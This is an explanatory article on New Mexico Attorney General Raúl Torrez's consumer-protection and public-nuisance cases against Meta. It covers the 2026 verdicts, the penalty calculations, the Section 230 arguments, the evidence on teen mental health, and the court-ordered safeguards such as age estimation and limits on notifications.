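# Raúl Torrez's case for state enforcement against technology platforms and AI products

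## Torrez's cases and the claim that companies deceived the public

Raúl Torrez, a Democrat and former prosecutor, has been attorney general of New Mexico since January 2023. He became known outside the state for suing Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He argues that states can already hold technology companies to account under ordinary consumer-protection statutes and the old doctrine of public nuisance, because the harm comes from how companies design and describe their products, not from what users post on them. During 2026, two New Mexico juries and two judges found against Meta and ordered it to pay a total of nearly $26 billion.

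Torrez is from New Mexico and studied at Harvard before earning a law degree at Stanford, according to KUNM's *Torrez highlights his experience as Attorney General and active litigation strategy* (2026). He worked briefly at a dot-com startup around 1999–2000. He later joined the US Department of Justice and was then elected district attorney of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. In November 2026 he ran for a second term as attorney general against the Republican Sam Kane. Davis (2026) reported in *National blue wave brings a high tide for Dems* that Democrats won every statewide race that month with around 60% of the vote, so Torrez keeps the office and its lawsuits.

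Parents who sue a platform have to show that it injured their own child, and they recover for that injury. A state attorney general instead sues in the name of the state. He can run an undercover investigation before any victim comes forward, seek a civil penalty for every violation, and ask a judge to change how a company treats everyone in the state. Torrez has relied on New Mexico's consumer-protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. He has also relied on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as public health or safety.

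### The lawsuits

The child-safety case began in 2023, when state investigators set up decoy Facebook accounts that appeared to belong to minors and received a flood of requests and messages, according to techyes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict* (2026). Torrez sued Meta on December 5, 2023, calling its platforms "prime locations for predators" in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Facebook parent sued by New Mexico*. The complaint also named Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as a defendant, but the final judgment is against Meta alone.

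Meta tried several ways to stop the case before trial. Within two weeks it moved the suit to federal court. After the case returned to Santa Fe, Meta argued that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over the company. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that Meta lost that argument in June 2024. Meta also invoked Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by others, but the court rejected that defense in May 2024.

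Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial in two. A jury heard the Unfair Practices Act claims between February 2 and March 24, 2026, deliberated for less than a day, and found 75,000 willful violations, for which it imposed $375 million. Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim himself in May. On August 6 he ruled for the state, ordered changes to the platforms, and added $567 million for youth mental health. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing for legislators, puts the total at $942 million.

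In September 2024, Torrez's office also sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, alleging that the app's design helps predators find children and extort them with sexual images.

Torrez's predecessor, Hector Balderas, filed the privacy case, which has produced by far the largest sum, on January 21, 2021, according to his statement from the New Mexico Department of Justice. The suit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consulting firm obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target advertising, including in the 2016 presidential election. Balderas chose to sue alone rather than join a coalition of other states pursuing Facebook, according to KANW (2026). Torrez continued the suit alone, and KLKN-TV's *Nearly a decade after the Cambridge Analytica scandal* notes that New Mexico was the only state to have taken the claims to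 trial.

Opening arguments took place on September 9, 2026. Later that month, the jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its own investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. On October 21, a different judge, Francis Mathew, set the penalty at $25 billion.

Neither case is over. Meta said in March that it would appeal the child-safety verdict, and in October that it would appeal the privacy ruling. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Torrez expects an appeal in the privacy case to take three or four years. Interest accrues at 15% a year, or roughly $10.3 million a day. If it does not compound, a failed four-year appeal would add another $15 billion. Mathew has yet to decide whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.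 Hendricks mentions no stay in describing the order. In its public response that day, Meta complained bitterly about doing business in New Mexico and said it would appeal, but did not say it would leave the state.

### From a false statement to a violation

The deception claim rests on New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* describes as a ban on unfair or deceptive conduct in trade, including false advertising. The act's definition of a deceptive practice covers a false or misleading statement, knowingly made in connection with selling goods or services, that may, tends to or does deceive someone. This definition helps the state because a company can break the law without deceiving anyone. A separate ban on unconscionable practices covers taking advantage of people's lack of knowledge or experience to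 a grossly unfair degree. The jury in the child-safety case found against Meta on both.

So the state needs a public statement (or a telling silence), evidence that the company knew better, and a gap between them wide enough to mislead. In the child-safety case the public side was Meta's repeated assurance that its platforms were safe for children. The internal side came from the company's own files, and Biedscheid later set much of it out in his August judgment:

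- In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to adults who behaved inappropriately toward children. The write-up reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens."
- In an October 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of "violating adult/minor connections" to People You May Know, a feature that suggests accounts to users.
- An August 2022 presentation on late-night use put 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users in a group showing behaviors associated with problematic use. It found that 7.4% were on the app at hours likely to displace sleep.

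The 2019 test is stronger evidence than the figures on problematic use. It is very hard to reconcile with a general assurance of safety, since it shows staff measuring the exact danger that worried parents. The figures are weaker because a behavior "associated with" a problem may not be caused by the app. But a deception claim does not require proof that the app caused the problem. It requires that the company knew of a risk and played it down, and an internal estimate is good evidence of that knowledge even if the estimate later turns out to be wrong.

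In *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*, an interview for the site Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2026) asked Torrez what had decided the jury. Torrez pointed less to any one document than to the contrast, across the whole record, between what Meta told customers and policymakers and what its own trust and safety staff were warning about. He described this as old logic applied to a new line of products, since carmakers, drug companies and tobacco companies have also had to answer for hiding known dangers.

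The privacy case has the same structure, but Facebook's promises were specific enough to check. After the scandal broke, the company vowed to tell users when apps had misused their data. It notified them about two apps out of thousands, Hendricks reports, while apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. It also promised a comprehensive investigation of app developers. Mathew found that the company knew at the time that it could not carry one out, largely because it had kept poor records and had failed to vet developers before giving them access. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that Mathew called the investigation that followed "willfully ineffective" and described a shared "song sheet" that senior leaders used to coordinate the public response. Promising to notify people and then sending almost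 no notices is a very clear case of deception, whereas Meta has more room to argue on appeal about the meaning of a vaguer claim like "Our platforms are safe."

### Why he need not prove an injury to one child

The day after the child-safety verdict, a Los Angeles jury also found against Meta, in a negligent-design case brought by individual plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs had to connect the product's design to what happened to particular people. Torrez told Hendrix that his statute does not require him to show that a given feature hurt a given person; it is enough that the company knew its product was dangerous and lied about it to the whole market.

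Biedscheid noted that both sides had presented evidence that mental health has many causes, including genes, family, friends and neighborhood. A defendant sued by one teenager can search that teenager's life for other explanations. Most of that defense is irrelevant to a claim about statements made to a whole state, which gives Torrez's approach a large advantage. Torrez saw that his approach gives up the detail about individual lives, which he found powerful in the California trial, and he hopes that the two kinds of suit will deter companies together.

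His account is slightly too simple, because jurors still have to consider what would have happened otherwise when they count violations. Jury Instruction 16 told them to count the New Mexico minors who had used the platform because they lacked proper information about the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. Torrez therefore had to persuade the jury that many children would have stayed off Instagram, though he did not have to name any of them.

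### The penalty arithmetic

The jury found 75,000 violations, which at the maximum of $5,000 each makes $375 million. New Mexico Trial Lawyers Association's *New Mexico Jury Delivers $375 Million Verdict Against Meta In Landmark Case* breaks the total into $187.5 million for each of two claims, unfair practices and unconscionable conduct, or 37,500 violations per claim. The jurors probably settled on about 37,500 young people and counted each of them once under each claim.

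The state had sought the maximum penalty for all 207,800 teenagers who used the sites each month in New Mexico, more than $2 billion in total, according to the Kiowa County Press. That total requires counting each teenager twice, since 207,800 × $5,000 is a little over $1 billion. The jury's figure of 37,500 is about 18% of the state's 207,800, so the jurors accepted the maximum penalty per violation but rejected more than four-fifths of the violations. They seem to have taken Instruction 16 seriously and concluded that most teenagers would have used the apps anyway.

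In the privacy case, by contrast, the jury found about 43.9 million violations (reports give 43,899,720 or 43,899,725). At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty is about $219.5 billion. The count is close to 1.7 million violations for each of the 26 statements, in a state of roughly 2.1 million people, so the jury probably multiplied the number of statements by something like the number of New Mexicans on Facebook. Matthew Nicholson, a lawyer for Meta, objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. His objection is strong against a count of this size but weaker against liability, because the statute covers statements that merely tend to deceive.

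Mathew held that the violations justified the full $5,000 each but reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, roughly $800 to $910 per violation, and Meta had proposed $3.45 billion, about $79 per violation. The judge based the severity of the penalty on the scale, duration, repetition and willfulness of the deception. It ran for more than 11 years, and many of the statements came from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. He also stressed that Facebook continued to make its promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. The evidence included a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it."

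The same statute, with the same cap per violation, thus produced maximum penalties almost 600 times apart because the violations were counted differently. The March count was of young people who would have acted otherwise, while the September count was apparently of statements multiplied by users. Torrez wants legislators to rewrite the act, and complains that nobody has adjusted the $5,000 cap for inflation in more than 50 years. A higher cap would matter in a case like the first one, where the jury imposed the maximum. In the privacy case, the judge stopped at about a ninth of the existing cap, and a clear rule on what counts as one violation would help both sides more.

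### Would the same arithmetic change how companies behave?

Critics of the March verdict said that $375 million was too little to matter to a company of Meta's size, and Torrez more or less agreed. Even the full $942 million was less than six days of Meta's profit. The company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

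Torrez replies that New Mexico is tiny. He told Hendrix that if "that same math and that same logic" were applied to California, New York, Florida or Texas, the bill would quickly grow large enough to change behavior. California has about 18 times New Mexico's population, so a verdict at the same rate per resident would come to nearly $7 billion, and verdicts in a few large states could together consume a substantial share of a year's profit. This assumes that other states' laws set similar penalties and that their judges let juries count in a similar way, and neither is guaranteed.

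The privacy ruling made part of the argument moot, since one small state by itself won a fine equal to more than 40% of Meta's annual profit. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports that the fine was the company's largest ever and that Torrez presented it as a warning to the rest of the industry.

A better test of Torrez's prediction came on August 26, 2026, twenty days after Biedscheid's judgment, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and add child-safety features to Instagram and Facebook. The agreement settled the claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement* (2026). This appears to be what Torrez had predicted, since many states sued and the company agreed to pay and change its products. It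 is harder to say how much of this New Mexico caused, because more than 40 attorneys general already had cases under way in April. The other states also received far less than New Mexico was awarded. The settlement averages about $335 million per jurisdiction, roughly a third of what the courts awarded New Mexico in the child-safety case alone. The gap was far wider on the Cambridge Analytica claims, which 46 states and two territories settled for a combined $459 million, less than 2% of what Mathew ordered for New Mexico. Meta could reasonably conclude that it should settle early with everyone, which is a kind of deterrence, though one that costs the company less than Torrez describes.

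Meta disputes the claim that it deceived the public, as well as the penalty. After the March verdict it said that it works hard to keep people safe and is "clear about the challenges" of removing bad actors and harmful content. If that is right, the public had been told of the risks and there was no deception to punish. Meta has also called the state's evidence selective. Any large company that studies its own failings will produce alarming documents, and a trial lawyer will pick the worst. This objection has some merit, and a company that expects its research to be used against it in court may do less of it. But the objection is a weak answer to the privacy findings, which concerned a promise that the company did not keep.

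Meta argues that the penalty breaches the limits on excessive fines in the state and federal constitutions. In its October filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), the company warned that a penalty on the scale the state wanted would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves." After the ruling, its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that Torrez's approach "makes it all but impossible to do business" in the state. These statements deserve some discount because they come from the losing party, but they point to a real weakness in relying on small states for deterrence. A company that faces a penalty far larger than anything it could earn in New Mexico might find it cheaper to leave the state than to change how it operates everywhere else.

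Mahoney also called the suit "a tax on speech." That charge is exaggerated, because the jury in the privacy case was judging Facebook's own statements about how it handles misinformation and hate speech, not the posts themselves. But a company can also avoid liability for broken promises by promising less. Meta could stop calling its platforms safe, publish a page of warnings, and leave the recommendation system unchanged. Torrez seems to have recognized this. In April, with $375 million already won, he told Hendrix that the nuisance phase would probably affect the company's behavior more, because there he could ask a judge to order changes to the product.

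## Why he says platform design is not protected speech

An order to change how Instagram works is harder to win than a fine for a false statement, because most of what Instagram shows people is other people's speech. Section 230 protects a company that carries such speech, and the First Amendment limits what any court may do about speech at all. Torrez replies that his case concerns the machinery and leaves the speech alone. His argument, as it emerges from his interviews and his office's filings, goes like this:

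1. A manufacturer may not build dangers into a product, know about them, and hide them from the public.
2. A social media platform is a product.
3. The platform's recommendation system, notifications and endless feeds are the company's own choices, not its users'.
4. So a court that holds the company liable for harm from those features is judging a manufacturer's conduct and is not punishing anyone for speech.

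Few people would dispute the first premise, which Torrez takes from the law on cars, drugs and tobacco. It concerns hiding a danger, so by itself it supports only the deception claim. The public nuisance claim does not require concealment, since a factory can be a nuisance even if its owner publishes readings of its smoke. Critics mostly attack the third premise.

Torrez also argued this by analogy in an August 2024 interview with Hendrix (2024), *New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez on His Lawsuit Against Meta*. He imagined a warehouse in Washington where pedophiles came every day to choose among children in stalls. He said people would call the police and ask what the owner knew, and nobody would stop to discuss the owner's First Amendment rights.

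The warehouse comparison fits the grooming allegations much better than the rest of the case. Everything that happens in the warehouse is a crime, whereas Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms are valuable to many New Mexicans. The warehouse's owner is also at fault for tolerating what other people do on his premises, which is close to the kind of liability that Section 230 rules out. To get past the statute, Torrez needs to show a fault in the platform's own design, such as features that lead predators to children. Meta's internal findings on whom Instagram recommended to groomers give him some evidence of that. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests," including an interest in little girls.

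### Getting past Section 230

Torrez's lawyers planned for Section 230 from the start. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice briefing, their complaint deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and instead attacked its conduct "in designing and maintaining its products." At the hearing on Meta's motion to dismiss, assistant attorney general Serena Wheaton said the issue was the design features and how people interact with them, as Montoya Bryan (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's request to be dropped from a lawsuit*.

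On May 30, 2024, Biedscheid let the consumer-protection and nuisance claims proceed but dropped Zuckerberg as a defendant. His refusal to dismiss the claims means only that the state's allegations, if true, would fall outside the immunity. The state's lawyers had also given Meta grounds to argue that the case was about content by telling the judge that Meta's algorithms spread sensational and harmful material.

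Biedscheid returned to the defense in his August 2026 judgment. New Mexico's Court of Appeals uses a three-part test from the federal Ninth Circuit, under which a company is immune if:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information; and
- someone else provided that information.

Meta plainly meets the first condition, so the dispute is over the other two, mainly whether the claim treats Meta as a publisher. Courts decide that by looking at the source of the alleged duty. A claim that Meta should have taken down a particular post fails because only a publisher has a duty to edit, while a claim that Meta should not send a 13-year-old phone notifications at three in the morning has a much better chance.

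The First Judicial District Court judgment records that Biedscheid found no binding precedent on comparable facts. He relied on three decisions from elsewhere:

- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit denied Snap immunity for Snapchat's Speed Filter, which allegedly encouraged reckless driving in combination with the app's system of rewards.
- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed some claims over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had promoted to a ten-year-old girl, who then accidentally hanged herself. The court reasoned that the promotion was TikTok's own expressive activity.
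- In a 2025 decision, also against TikTok, Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a claim over addictive features because it arose from a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, and not from any failure to edit or remove posts.

The Nevada decision is the closest match to New Mexico's case. *Lemmon* was easier because the filter could tempt a driver to speed regardless of what anyone else had posted. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity by treating the algorithm's selections as the company's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Torrez would therefore go some way toward conceding that recommendations are speech if he relied on *Anderson* to defeat Section 230. Biedscheid did not discuss this problem. He concluded in one paragraph that the state's claim concerned the impact of designs and features "rather than third-party content."

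Torrez told Hendrix in April that he expected some judges elsewhere to "conflate design and content." So far, most have agreed with him. On August 10, four days after Biedscheid's judgment, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 3–0 against Meta's and TikTok's claims of immunity from thousands of similar suits, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Massachusetts's highest court has also ruled on the subject in a case against Meta. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who defends Section 230, complained in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that the opinion severely limits Section 230 in that state and perhaps eliminates it. Appeals could still reverse the trend, and Carter (2026), in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubted that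 the March verdicts in New Mexico and California would survive appeal.

### The factory and its smoke

After defeating the immunity, the state still had to prove its nuisance claim. It sued under both New Mexico's nuisance statute and the older judge-made doctrine. Both require unreasonable interference with a public right, and the statute also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly and without lawful authority.

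The judgment's central analogy came from Meta's lawyers, who compared the company to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the judge could order. They said a court may tell the owner to stop the emissions and clean up the harm, but may not demolish the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He acknowledged in a footnote that the analogy might not hold up well.

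The analogy to factory pollution helps Torrez because it separates the harm from the speech. A factory's smoke is separate from the product it sells. Similarly, when Instagram introduces a stranger to a child, the introduction is a by-product that the child never wanted. The analogy works less well for a teenager who feels worse after an hour of posts about dieting, because the posts are both the product and the source of the harm.

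Meta argued that its services are private and that the state had merely added up many individual injuries. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American law on civil wrongs, pollution that deprives a hundred riverside landowners of water for their land is not for that reason alone a public nuisance, but pollution that kills the fish in a navigable river is, because everyone has lost the right to fish. Biedscheid held that the harm from Meta's platforms had similarly spread to the public, affecting schools, hospitals and police work. An assistant principal described students checking social media throughout class, and a psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a bed.

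Critics have good reason to say that Torrez is stretching public nuisance doctrine. The New Mexico precedents that Meta cited involved a bridge, a dance hall, a horse corral, a junkyard and a sewage plant, all of which affected a physical place. Biedscheid answered with a 1940 case, *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere*, in which the state's Supreme Court approved the use of an injunction against a man who practiced medicine without the skill to do so. He endangered a community's health, and no land was involved. The case shows that a nuisance need not concern a place, but one unqualified healer is very different from an app with more than a million users in the state. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), an expert witness for the state who welcomed the ruling, called it the first to find that a social media platform had caused a public nuisance. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from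 DC*, likewise called the theory the first of its kind.

To show that the interference was unreasonable, Biedscheid pointed to the 75,000 violations the jury found, since conduct that a statute forbids is unreasonable under the Restatement. The nuisance half of Torrez's case therefore rests partly on the jury's verdict, and the nuisance ruling would lose one of its grounds if an appeals court threw that verdict out. Biedscheid tried to guard against that by holding that the state had also proved unreasonableness in other ways.

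The state then had to show that Meta had contributed substantially to the harm. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need not be the only explanation, but it must be "reasonably connected as a significant link" to the injury. Meta had a fair point that other platforms may have contributed too. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The state's own representative testified that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Biedscheid replied that a polluter is not excused because others also pollute, and cited a California case that held makers of lead paint liable together. He also gave weight to New Mexico educators, who named Instagram as their biggest source of trouble.

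### One child in ten

All of this depends on whether social media harms young people's mental health. Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, produced the state's most striking estimate. He analyzed New Mexico's 2023 Youth Risk and Resiliency Survey, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, and drew on medical studies he had chosen for their strong designs. He concluded that 1 in 10 New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental-health concern that would not exist without social media.

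Ward's measure is an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if the exposure disappeared. If *P* is the actual rate of a problem and *P*₀ is the rate that would remain without social media, the fraction is (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*. Ward put it at 21% for young people with at least one concern. Together with the 1 in 10, this implies that about 48% of the age group has some concern and that about 38% would have one anyway. His estimates for particular problems varied widely:

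| Problem | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Sleeping less than eight hours | 15% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

The difficulty is that nobody can observe *P*₀. In the 2023 data, high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the heavy use or the depression came first, and unhappy teenagers may well scroll more. Adjustment helps only with influences that the survey measured. Ward's estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of Instagram, TikTok or a feature such as autoplay.

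Meta called Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, who testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental-health harm. Another Meta expert, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis. Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. He thought the other three had looked too narrowly at the evidence, and he noted that none of them regularly treats patients, though treating patients has little bearing on how to read a survey.

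The range of the state's evidence gave him a better reason. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments who cut back become less lonely and less depressed. These designs address whether the social media use or the depression came first. A civil court also needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. By that standard, the finding that social media contributes to the harm seems reasonable, though Ward's percentages look more precise than they are.

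Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that evidence that a design feature causes harm will be weaker when researchers test the feature alone, because the features do the damage in combination. A court can still find that the platform as a whole is a nuisance, but an order against any one feature becomes harder to justify.

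### Can anyone separate design from content?

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks a platform's design can't be separated from the content it presents. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless feed, autoplay and notifications, on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted or sue, so the harm must come from the posts. Goldman, whom he quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory," because a social media service consists of other people's content and configuring the service is an editorial choice about how to present it. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) describes the product-design label as a way for state authorities to bring suits that Section 230 and the First Amendment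 would otherwise block.

Casey Newton reverses the thought experiment in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* He imagines a platform that keeps the worst posts about self-harm and eating disorders but makes users tap a button to see each new one, and turns off autoplay and notifications. He thinks it obvious that fewer people would be harmed. He gives no data, but the guess is plausible, and together the two thought experiments suggest that the harm requires both the posts and the way the platform delivers them.

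That is enough for Torrez's purposes, because the legal test depends on the duty that the company broke, and content can still play a part in the injury. Similarly, a lawsuit over a car's bad brakes is about the brakes, even though the car hurts nobody until someone drives it.

But Newton also concedes that design and content lie on a spectrum. A midnight notification has little to do with the content of posts, while a ranking algorithm is closely tied to it. Biedscheid ran into the same problem after finding Meta liable. He declined to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommended posts, partly because they affect how people see content. Goldman could fairly ask how a feature can create liability if it is too close to speech for a judge to change. One answer is that ordering a company to display posts a certain way restrains speech more directly than making it pay for the harm, although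 a large enough payment has much the same effect.

Torrez's case is strongest for features that introduce people to each other. When Instagram suggests a child's account to an adult, the suggestion is Meta's own, and the danger comes from the contact that follows. Ingram, in *Social media may be bad for you*, objects that state investigators posing as a 13-year-old received private messages through a platform that was merely a neutral means of communication. That would be a good defense of a telephone company, but Instagram, unlike a telephone company, suggests whom to contact.

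Masnick also worries about who could be sued next. A forum for people with chronic illnesses makes a design choice when it emails members about replies, as does a local news site when it puts the newest comments first. The state's trial against Meta lasted nearly seven weeks, and few small sites could pay for a trial that long, even if they won. Much of Section 230's value to them is that it ends weak cases early.

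When Hendrix put a version of this criticism to him, Torrez said that his case was entirely about protecting children and that he rejected the choice between free expression and their safety. That describes how he uses the argument, but another attorney general could use it differently, since none of its three premises mentions children. The legal elements of his claims set firmer limits, because a small forum is unlikely to have lied to a whole state about known dangers or contributed substantially to a statewide health crisis. But a defendant may have to litigate for years to establish this, so Masnick's point about cost stands even if his fear of liability is overdone. The civil-liberties group EFF is calmer about the March verdicts and considers it good that they do not really set a legal precedent, though a ruling on appeal could.

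### What he wants from Congress

Torrez won without any change to Section 230, but he still wants Congress to change it. He told Hendrix that Congress should set clear standards for how platforms treat young users or, if it cannot, "dramatically either revise or repeal" the provision and let the states act. He argues that a law from the days of dial-up internet should not shield some of the largest companies in the world.

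On April 14, 2026, Torrez made the case on Capitol Hill with Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. He asked Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act with "a real duty of care" and to sunset the "outdated legal immunity," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action To Protect Children Online*. The Sunset Section 230 Act, which Durbin introduced with the Republican Lindsey Graham, would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. On August 7, the day after Biedscheid's judgment, Torrez listed Section 230 among the old laws that still limit his office, as Lohmann (2026) reported in *New Mexico Attorney General lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*.

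Repealing Section 230 goes well beyond his argument in court, where his lawyers said the law did not matter because they were not suing over content. But in 2024 he told Hendrix that platforms would have built different algorithms if they had faced liability for violent, abusive and terrorist material. That would make platforms liable for what users post, which would give his critics much better grounds for saying he wants to regulate speech.

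In *Repealing Section 230 Won't Protect Kids Online*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge expects that repeal would lead some platforms to delete anything that might bring a lawsuit, including discussions of abuse, sexuality and mental health where young people look for help. These platforms would also monitor users more closely to find such posts. It expects others to stop moderating, because each attempt to remove harmful posts could become evidence that they knew about the rest. A New York court created much the same incentive in 1995, when it held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year to remove it.

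Federal standards have risks too. Newton, who otherwise largely agrees with Torrez, fears that the Kids Online Safety Act would be used first against posts about drugs and eating disorders and eventually against posts by dissidents. At a hearing a month before Torrez's visit, members of the Senate Commerce Committee appeared skeptical of fully repealing Section 230, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026).

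Public Knowledge would prefer Congress to specify which design features fall outside the immunity. This would suit Torrez's case better than repeal. It would address his worry that judges in different states will read the provision differently, and it would keep the protection for users' posts.

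## Age verification and safer design: what he asked for and what the court ordered

While Congress argued over Section 230, Torrez asked Biedscheid to order changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico. Almost all of them depend on Meta knowing which users are minors. Without that information, the company cannot keep strangers away from children, silence their phones at night or limit their time on the apps. Torrez therefore told Hendrix in April that "real age verification" was the key.

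Biedscheid agreed. He wrote that Meta has to determine accurately whether a user has reached 13, when a child may open an account, and 18, when the protections for minors end. Otherwise adults will reach adolescents by claiming to be younger, and children under 13 will reach teenagers and adults by claiming to be older. Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, from estimates based on behavior to checks of identity documents, and age verification is its strict form.

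Torrez's other main demands appear in the interview and in KANW's *New Mexico Attorney General to propose mandated child safety protections* (2026):

- no end-to-end encryption for minors, meaning encryption that lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and not the company that carries it;
- no contact from adults whom a minor has not accepted as a connection;
- limits on algorithms that lead predators to children or exploit children's vulnerabilities;
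- no infinite scroll or autoplay for minors, and no push notifications at night or during school;
- a cap of 90 hours a month on minors' use of Meta's platforms; and
- an independent monitor.

The state also wanted Meta to hide like and share counts from minors, according to The Durango Herald, and to link every minor's account to a guardian's, according to Fortune (2026). Torrez considered the monitor essential because the technology will keep changing, and he did not expect a judge in Santa Fe to have the time or expertise to oversee every redesign.

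### What 95% accuracy would mean

Torrez told Hendrix that he wanted Meta to estimate young people's ages with about 95% accuracy. That sounds high, but adults on Instagram outnumber teenagers by more than five to one, so even a low error rate among adults produces many mistakes. The First Judicial District Court judgment gives Meta's own figures for New Mexico in March 2024: 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17, and 1,030,640 adults. If Meta misclassified 5% of each group:

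- about 9,800 teenagers would count as adults;
- about 51,500 adults would count as minors; and
- about 237,200 accounts would carry the label "minor," of which roughly 22% would belong to adults.

The equal error rates are an assumption. A real system would rarely mistake a 50-year-old for a teenager, and most of its errors would involve people close to 18. Meta could also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more dangerous, because the teenager loses every protection meant for minors. An adult mistaken for a minor has his hours capped and misses notifications until he proves his age.

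In court, the state asked for more than Torrez had mentioned to Hendrix. According to *New Mexico lays out remedy trial case for Meta age-verification, monitor* (Swift, 2026), the state's lawyers wanted 99% accuracy in keeping children under 13 off the apps. With a cutoff of 18, 99% accuracy would reduce the errors in the example to about 2,000 teenagers and 10,300 adults. That accuracy is much harder to reach with a cutoff of 13, because a 17-year-old may have a driver's license or a history of purchases, but a 12-year-old usually has neither. It is also hard to see how software could reliably tell 12 from 13.

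Meta replied in a filing that the 99% requirement "effectively requires Meta to shut down its services" for everyone in New Mexico, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta threatens to shut down apps in New Mexico*. Torrez answered that the dispute was "not about technological capability" and that Meta refused to put children first, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). At trial, Ackerman, a lawyer for the state, said the state wanted a "menu" of checks that would work better in layers, rather than one particular scheme, according to techyes' *Meta new mexico public nuisance injunctive relief*.

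Layering would help, but Torrez's answer doesn't address the technical difficulty of verifying age at 13. Biedscheid found the state's proposals for the youngest users unreasonable. They included using unproven technology and requiring children to obtain identification or have a judge determine their age.

### What Biedscheid granted

The August judgment gave Torrez much of what he wanted on contact, notifications and money, but little on age checks and algorithms.

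| What the state wanted | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Money to abate the harm, under a 15-year plan | $567 million, to spend over five years |
| Strict age verification | Refused; Meta must improve its own age estimates |
| 90-hour monthly cap for minors | Granted, counting Facebook and Instagram together |
| No notifications at night or during school | Granted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions for connected users' messages and urgent alerts |
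| Hidden like counts | Granted as a default that a parent can lift |
| No contact from unconnected adults | Granted; Meta also may not recommend minors' accounts to them |
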